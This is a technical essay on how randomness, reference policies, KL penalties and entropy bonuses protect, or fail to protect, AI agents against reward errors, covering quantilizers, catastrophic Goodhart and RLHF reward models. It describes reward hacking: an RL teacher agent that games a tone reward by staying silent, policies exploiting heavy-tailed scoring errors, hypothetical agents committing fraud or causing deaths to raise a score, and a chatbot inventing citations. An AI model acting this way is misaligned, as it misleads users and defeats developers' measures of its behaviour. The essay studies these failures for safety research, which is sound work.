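*Robust inattentive discrete choice* (Hansen, Miao and Xing, 2025) models an agent that finds attention costly and also doubts its probabilities. As in Matějka and McKay's model, each nat of information about the state lowers the agent's payoff by λ. Nature can move the agent's prior away from the baseline, with a penalty of θ per nat. The agent chooses what to learn and how to act on it to do as well as possible against nature's choice.

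In each state, the agent's choices follow the softmax formula with default probabilities and β = 1/λ. Doubt about the prior affects these choices only through the defaults. Nature puts more weight on states where the agent does badly, net of the cost of attention, and the agent chooses its defaults as if this pessimistic prior were true. Hansen and colleagues stress that the agent need not believe this prior, which is a device for finding a robust plan.

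Suppose the red bus is the fast one on 70% of days according to the commuter's records, and attention again costs 0.5 per nat. The table compares her best plans when she trusts the records, when θ is 0.5, and when θ is close to zero.

| Trust in the records | Chance of red that she plans for | Accuracy when red is fast | Accuracy when blue is fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 70% | 96.0% | 69.7% |
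| Partial (θ = 0.5) | 60.4% | 92.8% | 80.8% |
| Almost none | 50% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

As her trust falls, she loses some accuracy on days when red is fast and gains more on days when blue is fast. If the records are right, partial trust makes her average payoff, after subtracting the cost of attention, about 0.004 lower than it could have been.

Her choices are random in every row because attention is costly, and her doubts affect only which mistakes she makes. An observer could not detect her doubts from her choices, because a commuter who fully believed that red was fast on 60.4% of days would make the same choices as the one with partial trust.

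Doubts about the prior may be easier to detect if the agent's ambiguity aversion takes another form. *Rational Inattention with Ambiguity Aversion* (Fabbri, 2024) uses a smooth model, in which the agent weighs the candidate distributions instead of considering only the worst. Matějka and McKay's formula then gains an extra factor for each state, which depends on how ambiguous the situation is and how much the agent dislikes ambiguity.

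## Does the protection come from the randomness or from the reference policy?

The limit on the adversary behind the KL penalty depends on the reference policy, so the reference policy may provide as much of the protection as the randomness. The two effects are easier to separate in the quantilizer, which draws at random from the best-scoring fraction q of the reference policy's actions. Jessica Taylor, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in a 2016 paper, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes it. It is meant for designers who can score every action but know that the score leaves things out.

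### The quantilizer's guarantee

Suppose the true reward of action x is r(x) − c(x), where r(x) is the score and c(x) is a hidden cost. The theorem assumes that the cost is never negative and that its average under the reference policy is at most k:

c(x) ≥ 0 for every x, and Σ p₀(x) c(x) ≤ k

The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is then at most k/q, which is 10 times the limit for the reference policy when q = 10% and 100 times when q = 1%.

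A quantilizer takes each action at most 1/q times as often as the reference policy does, so p(x) ≤ p₀(x)/q. Multiplying both sides by c(x) and summing over the actions proves the result.

Suppose the reference policy takes each of 1,000 actions equally often, and their hidden costs average at most 1. The costs then total at most 1,000, but nobody knows which actions have them. A policy that always takes the top-scoring action has a cost of 1,000 if that action has the whole total. A quantilizer with q = 1% picks at random from the ten top-scoring actions, so its expected cost is at most 100, however the costs are distributed. The table also assumes scores that run from 1 to 1,000 in steps of 1, in the same units as the costs.

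| Draws from | Average score | Worst-case expected cost | Guaranteed true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top action | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Top 10 | 995.5 | 100 | 895.5 |
| Top 45 | 978 | 22.2 | 955.8 |
| Top 100 | 950.5 | 10 | 940.5 |
| All 1,000 | 500.5 | 1 | 499.5 |

No deterministic policy guarantees more than 0, since the full cost of 1,000 could fall on whichever action it takes. The quantilizer's randomness therefore protects against these errors, provided the costs are fixed before the draw.

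Taylor also proved that no policy with the same limit on its cost has a higher average score than a quantilizer. If a policy took some action more than 1/q times as often as the reference policy does, a hidden cost on that action alone would break the limit. The best policy therefore takes the highest-scoring actions as often as the limit allows and never takes the rest, which is what a quantilizer does.

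It is less clear how to build a quantilizer. A designer can draw actions from the reference policy and pick at random among the best, but this takes many draws when q is small. In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, one participant said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

### The same randomness with another reference policy

Under Taylor's assumptions, the worst-case expected cost of any policy p is k times the largest value of p(x)/p₀(x), because the worst case puts the whole hidden cost on the action with the largest ratio. Entropy does not appear in this formula. The table compares three policies when k = 1:

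| Policy | How often the reference takes each of these actions | Entropy | Worst-case expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one action | 50% | 0 | 2 |
| Ten actions, 10% each | 0.1% | 2.30 | 100 |
| Ten actions, 10% each | 0.0001% | 2.30 | 100,000 |

The deterministic policy has the lowest worst-case cost. The other two are equally random, but one has a worst-case cost a thousand times higher because it picks actions the reference policy almost never takes.

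Randomizing helped in the example with 1,000 actions because the reference policy took each action only 0.1% of the time, so always taking one of them gave a probability ratio of 1,000. When the reference policy takes one action most of the time, always taking that action is nearly as safe as copying the whole policy. If a nurse gives the standard dose to 95% of her patients, a machine that gives it to everyone has at most about 1.05 times her average hidden cost.

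MIRI likewise cautions that a quantilizer depends strongly on its reference policy. Its summary gives the example of an AI system whose task is to cure cancer. One way to lower the number of cancer deaths is to make more people die of something else. If people almost never do anything like that, a quantilizer based on their behaviour is unlikely to do it either, however well the action scores. MIRI makes the same argument about an agent that might hand its task to a pure maximizer.

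The protection weakens as q falls. Suppose 0.1% of salespeople's actions are fraudulent, and those actions score highest. A quantilizer with q = 10% commits fraud 1% of the time, one with q = 1% does so 10% of the time, and one with q = 0.1% always does.

### The limit for a KL-regularized policy

A KL-regularized policy tilts the reference policy exponentially by reward, as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) puts it, but the size of the tilt is limited. Each action's ratio to the reference policy is:

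pᵦ(x)/p₀(x) = exp(β r(x)) / Σ p₀(y) exp(β r(y))

The denominator is an average, so it lies between its smallest and largest terms. If the rewards span a range R, the ratio therefore lies between exp(−βR) and exp(βR). With β = 2 and R = 1, the policy takes any given action at most 7.4 times as often as the reference policy does, and its hidden cost under Taylor's assumptions is at most 7.4k.

This limit covers much larger errors than the adversary behind the KL penalty can cause. With β = 2, the adversary that Brekelmans and colleagues describe can lower the reward for an action by no more than 3.5 if the reference policy chooses that action once in 1,000 times. In Taylor's setting, the hidden cost of such an action can reach 1,000.

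A quantilizer still scores better for the same protection. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the reference policy is uniform, a KL-regularized policy with β = 2 takes the top action 2.3 times as often as the reference policy does and averages a score of 0.66. A quantilizer with the same maximum ratio draws from the top 43% of actions and averages 0.78.

### When a uniform reference policy does harm

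A limit on the ratio is useful only if the reference policy rarely takes ruinous actions. Suppose 100 of 1,000 actions are ruinous and the reference policy is uniform, which is the same as giving the agent an entropy bonus. With β = 2 and R = 1, each action keeps at least 13.5% of its reference probability, so the agent takes a ruinous action at least 1.35% of the time. This is true even if the score correctly ranks all the ruinous actions last, in which case a deterministic maximizer would never take one.

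The next table compares this uniform reference policy with a careful one that takes ruinous actions only one time in a million. When ruinous actions rank last, they all score 0 and every other action scores 1. When they rank first, the scores are reversed. The last three columns show how often the KL-regularized policy takes a ruinous action.

| β | Largest possible ratio | Uniform reference, ruin ranks last | Uniform reference, ruin ranks first | Careful reference, ruin ranks first |
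|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 3.9% | 23% | 0.0003% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 1.5% | 45% | 0.0007% |
| 5 | 148 | 0.07% | 94% | 0.015% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 0.0005% | 99.96% | 2.2% |

In this example, most of the protection comes from the reference policy. If the score mistakenly ranks ruinous actions first, a deterministic maximizer always takes one. At β = 2, randomizing around the uniform reference policy lowers the probability of a ruinous action to 45%, and switching to the careful reference policy lowers it to 0.0007%.

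Raising β makes a uniform reference policy less harmful when the score is right, but removes the protection when the score is wrong. β must be about 11.6 to get the rate of ruin below one in a million when ruinous actions rank last. At that setting, the policy would almost always choose a ruinous action if those actions ranked first.

The harm can be much worse when most possible actions are useless. Suppose only one in a billion strings of 20 words is a sensible sentence. With a uniform reference policy over strings and β = 2, the policy produces a sensible sentence at most about 7 times in a billion, even if every sensible sentence gets the highest score.

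### Hidden gains as well as hidden costs

Taylor's theorem assumes that the score may overestimate an action but never underestimates it. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, also considers cases where the hidden part of the reward is positive, so the score can underestimate an action. He still assumes that the reference policy loses at most k, on average, to the hidden part.

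Gains on some actions allow larger losses on others for the same average loss. Suppose that each of the 1,000 actions may have a hidden gain of up to 1. In the worst case, the 990 actions outside the top ten all have this gain, so losses on the top ten can total 1,990 while the average loss stays at 1. The quantilizer's worst-case expected loss then rises from 100 to 199. Without a limit on the hidden gains, this worst-case loss has no limit either.

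Carey works out which policy has the best guarantee in each case:

| Possible hidden effects | Policy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Losses of any size, gains up to a limit | A quantilizer |
| Losses up to a limit, gains of any size | The top-scoring action or the reference policy |
| Losses and gains of any size | The reference policy |

In the second case, suppose no action can lose more than 50. Randomness then no longer protects, because all of the top ten actions could lose the full 50. Drawing from them guarantees only 945.5, while always taking the top action guarantees 1,000 − 50 = 950.

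This matters when ordinary actions have large effects, some good and some bad, a situation in which MIRI says quantilizers behave poorly. Suppose each of a trader's usual deals gains or loses $100 for reasons the score does not capture, and these gains and losses cancel out on average. The best-scoring 1% of deals could all be losing ones. A quantilizer choosing from that 1% would then lose $100 on every deal, although the trader it is based on breaks even on these gains and losses.

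Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, a car should reach a finish line quickly but is scored on how far right it is. In another, a robot should hop forward but is scored on how far it leans. The third is a pinball game in which an agent can keep scoring by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers learned from the best-scoring human demonstrations, and on all three tasks they did better than an agent trained to maximize the score.

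Quantilizers did less well against an agent that imitated all the demonstrations. The quantilizer with q = 1% clearly beat it at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator in the other two tasks. Pinball was the only task that met the theorem's assumptions. In the hopping task, the agents took the average of the movements their networks predicted at each step instead of drawing movements at random, so the quantilizer's advantage came from the demonstrations it had learned from.

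### Linked and independent errors

The limit on average cost links the errors in Taylor's setting, because if one action costs 1,000, the others must cost nothing. If each action could cost 1,000 regardless of the rest, the top ten could all cost 1,000 at once. Choosing at random among them would then have the same worst case as always taking the top action.

The same distinction matters in planning over many steps. A Markov decision process, a standard model of such planning, has a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities of the next state given each state and action. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, 2013) studies planners who have to estimate these probabilities and want a policy that does well even if the estimates are wrong.

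Suppose a delivery robot can use either of two aisles in a warehouse, and is less likely to get through an aisle where a crew is working. If there may be crews in both aisles, the errors are independent, and the worst case for every policy is a crew in both, so flipping a coin doesn't help. If there is only one crew, the errors are linked, and flipping a coin helps the robot as it helped the traveller who feared that one of her two roads was closed.

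If the errors for each state and action are independent, at least one of the best policies is deterministic, because the same worst case applies to every action. If the errors are independent between states but linked between the actions in a state, the best policy may have to randomize. If they are also linked between states, it may have to remember what has happened so far. For example, if a crew spends the whole day on one side of the warehouse, a robot that has met the crew on the left should keep right at the next junction.

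The errors that the adversary behind the KL penalty can cause are also linked, which is why mixing improved the worst case there.

### Caution without a coin

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that is protected by pessimism and a trusted default. The agent has many possible models of the world and updates their probabilities as it learns. It takes the most probable models until they cover, say, 95% of its beliefs, then finds the deterministic policy whose worst-case performance across those models is best. If a trusted mentor seems likely to do much better than this worst case, the agent lets the mentor act. The mentor can be a person or a policy that designers know to be safe.

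Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with a probability as close to 1 as the designer likes, never be the first to cause an event that has not happened before. The designer doesn't have to specify which events to avoid, although they must belong to a class that the agent's world-models can describe. The proof works because past observations can't rule out a model in which some unprecedented event leads to a terrible outcome. A sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps such a model among those it considers, and so avoids the event.

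An apprentice electrician can work the same way. He does only the kinds of jobs he has seen done safely and calls his supervisor about anything new. He never needs to choose at random, but he has no protection if his supervisor makes a disastrous mistake.

The agent does use randomness to decide when to defer. It samples a world-model and a model of the mentor from its beliefs, then calculates how well the mentor would do. It defers if the mentor's estimated performance beats its own worst case by more than a random margin, or if its own worst case is zero. This randomness helps the agent learn from the mentor. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and the chance that it defers falls to zero.

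Cohen and Hutter consider only deterministic policies, on the grounds that one of them is always optimal. That is true in any single world-model, but a random policy can have a better worst case over several. If the agent's list contains one model with the crew in the left aisle and another with the crew in the right, choosing an aisle by coin flip has a better worst case than committing to either one. The agent gives up this gain, but its safety result doesn't depend on it.

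The result assumes that the true world is among the agent's models, and the calculations are too large to carry out in practice. Extreme pessimism can also do more harm than good, as it did in experiments by Chris Gaskett that Cohen and Hutter cite.

### A reference policy that is only a guess

When a language model learns from rewards through reinforcement learning (RL), the reference policy is usually an earlier model trained to predict human writing. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy can stay close to such a model and still behave very differently from the people that model imitates.

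Suppose people never take a certain ruinous action, but the model has too little data on their behaviour to rule it out and gives it a probability of 1%. The imitation is excellent by the usual measure, since the KL divergence from the people to the model is only about 0.01. Yet a KL-regularized policy with β = 2 and R = 1 can take the ruinous action up to 6.9% of the time. This is within the limit of 7.4 times the model's probability, even though the ratio to the people's probability is infinite.

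Their main theorem is about an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives simpler ones more weight. Each hypothesis has a twin that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened, and then predicts whatever behaviour earns the most reward. Past data can't distinguish the two, so if the twin takes 20 more bits to describe, the imitator gives it about a millionth of the original's weight. An agent can therefore wait for the event and then maximize reward for the rest of its life, with a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most about 20 bits, or 14 nats.

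More training data barely helps, because although the imitator may learn to predict people very well, some fairly simple event will always not have happened yet. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

They also looked for this effect in Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation and rewarded it when the student's replies had a positive tone. Mixtral wrote the student's lines and served as the reference policy. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. They limited the agent's total KL divergence from the reference policy to either 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

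With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student fell silent too. Starting this pattern used much of the allowance, but continuing it used very little. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less reliably. Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, rated the untrained model's conversations above the 10-nat agent's in 85% of comparisons and above the 20-nat agent's in 89%.

An agent allowed 10 nats of divergence from the reference policy can always do something that the policy does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence. If they are right, the agent was within 10 nats of Mixtral but further than that from the people whose writing Mixtral had learned to predict. The experiment was small and did not test whether the most rewarding behaviour is usually simple, which the theorem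 relies on. The agent's behaviour was also bad rather than catastrophic.

Changing the measure of distance does not solve the problem. Cohen and colleagues show that a limit on total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes, is worse than a KL penalty even with a perfect reference policy. If the reference policy never took a ruinous action, a KL penalty would rule that action out, but a 1% limit on total variation distance would let the agent take it almost 1% of the time.

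Instead, they propose a pessimistic reference policy. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person gives it, and asks for help with whatever probability is left over:

| | Action A | Action B | Action C | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model of the person | 70% | 30% | 0% | |
| Second model of the person | 50% | 40% | 10% | |
| Pessimistic reference policy | 50% | 30% | 0% | 20% |

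If the true model of the person is among the plausible ones, the pessimistic probability of an action is never higher than the person's own. A policy within a given KL divergence of this reference policy is then at least as close to the person. The agent cannot take an action that the person might never take, such as C. It needs help less often as it learns. However, nobody yet knows how to compute such a reference policy for a large model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate one, but they are reluctant to rely on this where a mistake could be catastrophic.

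## Which reward errors does the hedge cover in trained systems?

Even with a perfect reference policy, the hedge behind the KL penalty covers only limited reward errors. The adversary that Brekelmans and colleagues describe must keep the average of exp(β × reduction), weighted by the reference policy, at or below 1. No term in that average is negative, so no single action's term can exceed 1 either. If c(x) is the reduction for action x, this means:

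c(x) ≤ (1/β) log [1/p₀(x)]

The adversary can approach this cap only by adding very large bonuses to all the other actions. The table gives the cap for three reference probabilities.

| Reference probability | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2.30 | 1.15 | 0.23 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.91 | 3.45 | 0.69 |
| 1 in a million | 13.8 | 6.91 | 1.38 |

An overlooked loss of 1,000 is far outside the robust set in every case. At β = 2, the set could include it only if the reference policy took the action with probability below about 10⁻⁸⁶⁹.

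The cap is higher for less likely answers, and a language model gives most individual answers a tiny probability. But a scoring error often affects many answers at once, and the adversary's constraint then applies to the whole group. Suppose 1% of the reference model's answers flatter the user, and the score overrates all of them by the same amount. At β = 2, the cap is 2.30, however unlikely each answer is.

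The bonuses matter too. Suppose one action has an overlooked loss and the score is right about all the others. No loss of this kind is in the robust set, however small, because no bonus offsets it. The designer can still get a weaker guarantee by subtracting the same constant from every reduction until the average is exactly 1. The policy's expected true reward is then at least:

F(p) − (1/β) log Σ p₀(x) exp(β c(x))

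For an action with a reference probability of 1 in 1,000 and β = 2, the second term is:

| Overlooked loss | Deduction from the guarantee |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 |
| 3 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 6.5 |
| 1,000 | 996.5 |

Losses well below 3.45 hardly affect the guarantee, but almost all of any loss beyond that is subtracted from it. The policy itself loses much less than the last row suggests. With scores from 0 to 1, the limit on the policy's ratio to the reference policy caps its expected loss at 7.4.

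### Catastrophic Goodhart

The deduction is infinite if the amounts by which a score overrates the reference policy's answers are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. The average of exp(βc) is then infinite for every positive β, so no penalty, however strong, gives a guarantee of this kind.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* what can go wrong in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where developers train a reward model on people's judgements and then train a language model to score well on it. A KL penalty keeps the language model close to the base model it started from. They write the score as U = V + X, where V is the answer's true value and X is the error.

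They prove that if the base model's scores are heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model. The policy raises the probability of answers that score above a high threshold t to c/t, where c is a constant, and otherwise behaves like the base model. These answers add at least c to the average score. They add roughly (c/t) log(1/p) to the KL divergence, where p is the base model's probability of scoring above t. With a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence approaches zero as t rises.

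For example, suppose the base model's answers score above t with probability 1/t³, which makes their average score 1.5. With c = 10, the policy does as follows:

| Threshold t | How often the base model exceeds it | How often the policy exceeds it | KL divergence (nats) | Rise in average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 | 15 |
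| 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 0.01% | 0.002 | 15 |

If the scores instead had a light tail, with probability e⁻ᵗ of exceeding t, the same method would raise the average by about 10 and require close to 10 nats at every threshold in the table.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that when true value is light-tailed, a small KL divergence can raise its average only slightly, so almost all of the rise in score is error. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The policy is not necessarily worse than the base model, but its high score is not evidence of improvement. The policy's randomness does not help either. In the last row of the table, the policy behaves like the base model 99.99% of the time, so it is about as random as the base model.

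A quantilizer has a similar problem. Kwa and colleagues consider a policy that, like a quantilizer, draws from the base model's answers that score above a threshold. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value does, the average true value of these answers falls back to the base model's average as the threshold rises, because an extremely high score is much more likely to come from a huge error than from a very good answer.

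Light-tailed errors are safer if they are also independent of true value. Then, if true value has no upper limit, the KL-regularized policy's average true value grows without limit as the designer weakens the penalty. Light tails alone are not enough. In one of the paper's examples, true value follows a bell curve and the scorer makes errors only on answers of fairly ordinary value. These errors average zero at every level of value, but they are large enough that nearly all the highest-scoring answers are of ordinary value.

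The theorem shows that bad policies with high scores exist, but training may not find them. With a heavy-tailed score and a fixed penalty, the sum Z in the softmax formula is infinite, so there is no best policy and the outcome depends on how training proceeds. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the KL divergence would both keep growing, which could also raise true value. They think training is more likely to find a bad policy with a high score if developers cap the KL divergence or adjust the penalty to hold it at a target.

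Developers can prevent this failure by limiting the reward to a fixed range, but that can introduce other errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading program rewarded for profit. If its designers limit the reward, the program has no incentive to make gains larger or losses smaller beyond those limits.

### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a Pythia-based model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha with 7 billion. They used each model to score 30,000 strings of random tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat.

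Pythia's scores for random strings and Starling's scores for texts written by Llama were close to a bell curve, which has a light tail. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the result for Llama's texts, because a chatbot is a more realistic base model than a source of random tokens.

Sampling rarely finds extreme scores, so they also searched directly for strings that Starling scores highly, by changing tokens. The highest-scoring string they found was of little use to a policy. Producing it 1% of the time would raise the average score by less than 0.03 and require a divergence of about 13.4 nats. With the same divergence, a policy could instead always draw from the highest-scoring 1 in 600,000 or so of Llama's answers.

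These results make catastrophic Goodhart less likely for these two models but do not rule it out. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. The errors could also be heavy-tailed even if the scores are light-tailed, though Kwa and colleagues think this would be unusual. Both models are small by today's standards, and later ones may behave differently.

The assumption that reward errors are independent of quality is more doubtful than the assumption that they are light-tailed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had earlier found that training too hard on a reward model lowers the answers' true quality. This should not happen if errors are both light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors are not independent, because answers that exploit the reward model may have features people dislike. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain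 why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

Putting an upper limit on the reward does not solve the problem either. In Cohen and colleagues' experiment, a teacher learned to say nothing even though its reward had a maximum, so heavy tails cannot explain its behaviour.

### Does training with an entropy bonus make agents robust?

Most experiments on randomness and robustness use simulated robots. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning rewards an agent for doing its task and, at every step, for the entropy of its policy.

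Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove guarantees against altered rewards and against changes in how the environment responds to actions. The second guarantee covers performance on a reward r only if the agent trains on a more pessimistic reward, which depends on log r and on how unpredictable the environment is. It does not cover performance on the reward used in training.

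In one experiment, Eysenbach and Levine trained two agents to push a puck to a goal with a simulated robot arm, then put three blocks across the direct route. The agents used the same training code, but one received an entropy bonus a thousand times larger than the other's. The agent with almost no bonus always took the same route and nearly always hit the blocks. The other took many routes, some of which went around the blocks.

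This result resembles the case of the traveller who flips a coin between two roads. But Eysenbach and Levine did not run the second agent with its randomness switched off, so we cannot tell whether it needed to randomize during the test or had learned a better route in training.

The same uncertainty applies to their peg-insertion test, in which a search program moved the hole to the worst place within a given distance. Both agents nearly always succeeded when the hole moved only slightly. At 1.5 or 2 centimetres only the maximum-entropy agent still succeeded, and at larger distances neither did.

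Another test came closer to separating the two effects. An agent had to cross a map while avoiding penalized areas, and then faced a new obstacle. When Eysenbach and Levine added random noise to an ordinary agent's movements, it could get around the obstacle, but it also strayed into the penalized areas. The maximum-entropy agent had learned to move precisely near those areas and more randomly elsewhere. Randomness during the test was therefore enough to get around the obstacle, while training determined where the agent could move randomly without straying into penalized areas.

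Eysenbach and Levine also tested agents on four standard movement tasks with the worst reward in the robust set. For a policy p, that reward is the original reward r minus log p, and its average is the expected reward plus the policy's entropy. The maximum-entropy agent had trained to maximize this same quantity, apart from the weight on entropy. Its high score therefore shows that training worked, but not that the agent would cope with the mistakes designers actually make.

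In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) separate the effects of training from those of randomness during use. They train an agent with an entropy bonus and a penalty for failure, then always take the likeliest action in each situation. The resulting policy is still robust when they disturb its actions with more noise than it had in training.

The entropy bonus has this effect because it changes which situations the agent prefers. Suppose an agent on a grid can step in four directions. In the open, all four are safe, so a safe policy's entropy can reach log 4, or 1.39. At the edge of a cliff, only three are safe, so its entropy can reach only log 3, or 1.10. The agent therefore gives up some of its bonus by walking along the edge. In Massiani and colleagues' cliff example, a larger bonus moved the agent's most likely path further from the edge, which made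 the trip longer.

This protection works without randomness during use, but only if the penalty is correct. If the designers forgot to penalize falling, the agent would treat a step off the cliff as one more available option. The experiments also tested disturbed actions, so they do not show that an entropy bonus helps when the reward is wrong.

Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025), in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, also find an effect of training. They trained ten agents at each of five levels of entropy bonus to control chaotic systems, then added noise to what the agents observed. Agents trained with the bonus were more robust, even though the bonus had fallen to zero a quarter of the way through training. They link this robustness to flatter solutions, in which small changes to the network's parameters matter less. The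 experiment does not completely separate the effect of training with the bonus from the effect of acting randomly, because an agent can remain somewhat random after its bonus ends.

### When the entropy bonus misleads

The preference for situations with many options can also lead an agent away from a good outcome. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives an example in which an agent chooses two numbers in turn, each between −1 and 1. If the first number is negative, the agent reaches a good state; otherwise it reaches a bad one. In the good state, a second number between −0.1 and 0.1 earns a reward of 1, and any other number earns −20. In the bad state, every number earns −1.

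An ordinary agent goes to the good state and earns 1. For an agent with an entropy bonus of weight 1, the width of the safe range matters as well. Entropy for a continuous choice can be negative, and for an even spread it is the log of the range's width:

| State | Reward | Width of the useful range | Entropy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 0.2 | −1.61 | −0.61 |
| Bad | −1 | 2 | 0.69 | −0.31 |

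The bad state has the higher total, so an agent that followed the softmax formula exactly would go there about 57% of the time. Zhang and colleagues trained an agent with soft actor-critic (SAC), a common maximum-entropy method whose policies are bell-shaped, and the centre of its policy settled in the wrong half. Switching off the randomness after training would not have helped, because the agent's most likely first choice led to the bad state.

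They prove that this can happen in any task with continuous actions. Adding suitable extra states can make the maximum-entropy agent behave in any desired way at a chosen point, without changing what an ordinary agent should do. Doing this throughout the task can give the maximum-entropy agent the worst policy available in the original task.

Zhang and colleagues then compared SAC with PPO, another common training method, which they ran without an entropy bonus. They trained each method five times per task. SAC did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle along a curve, flying a four-rotor drone along a path and controlling a four-legged robot. It did better at swinging up a two-part arm, getting around a wall and hopping on one leg. On the drone task, SAC learned quickly with a simplified model that had only two controls, but it always failed when the agent had to control all four rotors.

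SAC and PPO differ in more than the entropy bonus, so this comparison alone does not show that entropy caused the failures. Zhang and colleagues therefore modified SAC to ignore the bonus wherever it changed the estimated value of actions too much. This corrected most of the mistakes in the vehicle and drone tasks, which suggests that the bonus was responsible. They did not test the agents with their randomness switched off. They also used the same rewards for training and testing, so the results show that an entropy bonus can hurt performance when the reward is right, but not whether it helps when the reward is wrong.

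An entropy bonus also does not depend on what the agent is unsure about. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021) shows that a policy trained with such a bonus can do arbitrarily worse in new situations than one that bases its randomness on its uncertainty. For example, a fixed entropy bonus encourages an agent to take random turns both in unfamiliar mazes, where this may help, and in mazes like those it trained on, where the agent should simply walk to the exit.

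### What sampling does in a language model

Reinforcement learning tends to make policies less random as they improve. In the task with the wall, PPO's choices narrowed before it had found a way around, and it then explored even less. Researchers see a similar loss of randomness when they train language models, and call it entropy collapse. They usually worry about its effect on exploration, since a model that always gives the same answer cannot discover a better one. Preventing the collapse to preserve exploration may keep the model random, but it does not direct the randomness at possible reward errors.

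A KL penalty preserves variety only among answers with equal scores, which keep the proportions they had in the reference policy. If two styles of answer are equally common at first and the reward model scores one 0.5 higher, the best policy uses the higher-scoring style 73% of the time at β = 2 and over 99% of the time at β = 10. If the difference in scores is a mistake, the policy has lost most of the variety that might have hedged against it.

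Wording can also remain highly varied without giving any protection. A model that states the same false claim in 1,000 equally likely ways has an entropy of 6.9 nats but is wrong every time.

Whatever hedge remains after training also depends on how the developer runs the model. Suppose the two equally scored answers from the earlier example are single words, and the model gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%. Sampling then guarantees an expected value of at least 0.4, whichever one is worthless. Developers often lower the sampling temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become 69% and 31%, and the guarantee falls to 0.31. If the program always takes the most likely token, the guarantee is 0.

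Sampling can also produce unwanted behaviour that doesn't appear when a system always takes the likeliest token. Suppose a chatbot does not know the source of a quotation. When it samples, it begins 40% of its answers with a phrase admitting this, and the rest with one of three other phrases, each used 20% of the time and followed by an invented source. It therefore invents a source in 60% of its answers when it samples, but never when it always takes the likeliest token. If the honest answers were split among the three phrases instead, and the invented sources all followed the 40% phrase, always taking the likeliest token would give an invented source every time. A safety test in one mode is therefore weak evidence of how the system behaves in the other.

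Asking a model to randomize is unreliable because the model may favour one option. If a chatbot asked to pick a colour for the bet on the unknown urn says "red" 70% of the time, the maxmin agent's guarantee falls from 0.5 to 0.42. A program that draws a random number outside the model avoids this bias.

None of the experiments described here tested whether sampling hedges a language model against reward errors. A direct test would fix the trained model and a set of possible errors, then compare the worst-case true reward of its sampled answers with that of the best deterministic policy. Comparing models trained with and without an entropy bonus would not be enough, because the bonus can change what a model does even when it no longer randomizes, as in the cliff example.

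## What happens to the protection when a policy is sampled many times?

A guarantee on expected loss applies to the average over the policy's random draws. How reassuring it is depends on how often the policy draws and whether later draws can make up for a bad one.

In the earlier example, two answers score equally and one of them is worthless. If 1,000 people ask the question and the program picks an answer separately for each person, with equal probabilities, the expected number who get the worthless answer is 500, and the actual number will be between 469 and 531 with about 95% probability. If the program picks once, with the same probabilities, and sends everyone that answer, the expected number is still 500, but either all 1,000 people get the worthless answer or none do.

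The scoring error is the same for all 1,000 people, so the diversification comes entirely from drawing independently for each person. Copies of a program lose this diversification if they share a random seed or reuse a stored answer.

Fresh draws also weaken the objection that an agent still holds an ambiguous bet once the coin has landed. Suppose an agent thinks the chance of red is between 0.3 and 0.7, divides its stake into equal tickets on the same ball, and flips a separate coin to choose each ticket's colour. After the coins land, it holds some red tickets and some black ones. The table shows the worst-case expected share of tickets that win, averaged over the coin flips.

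| Number of tickets | Worst case after the coins have landed |
|---|---|
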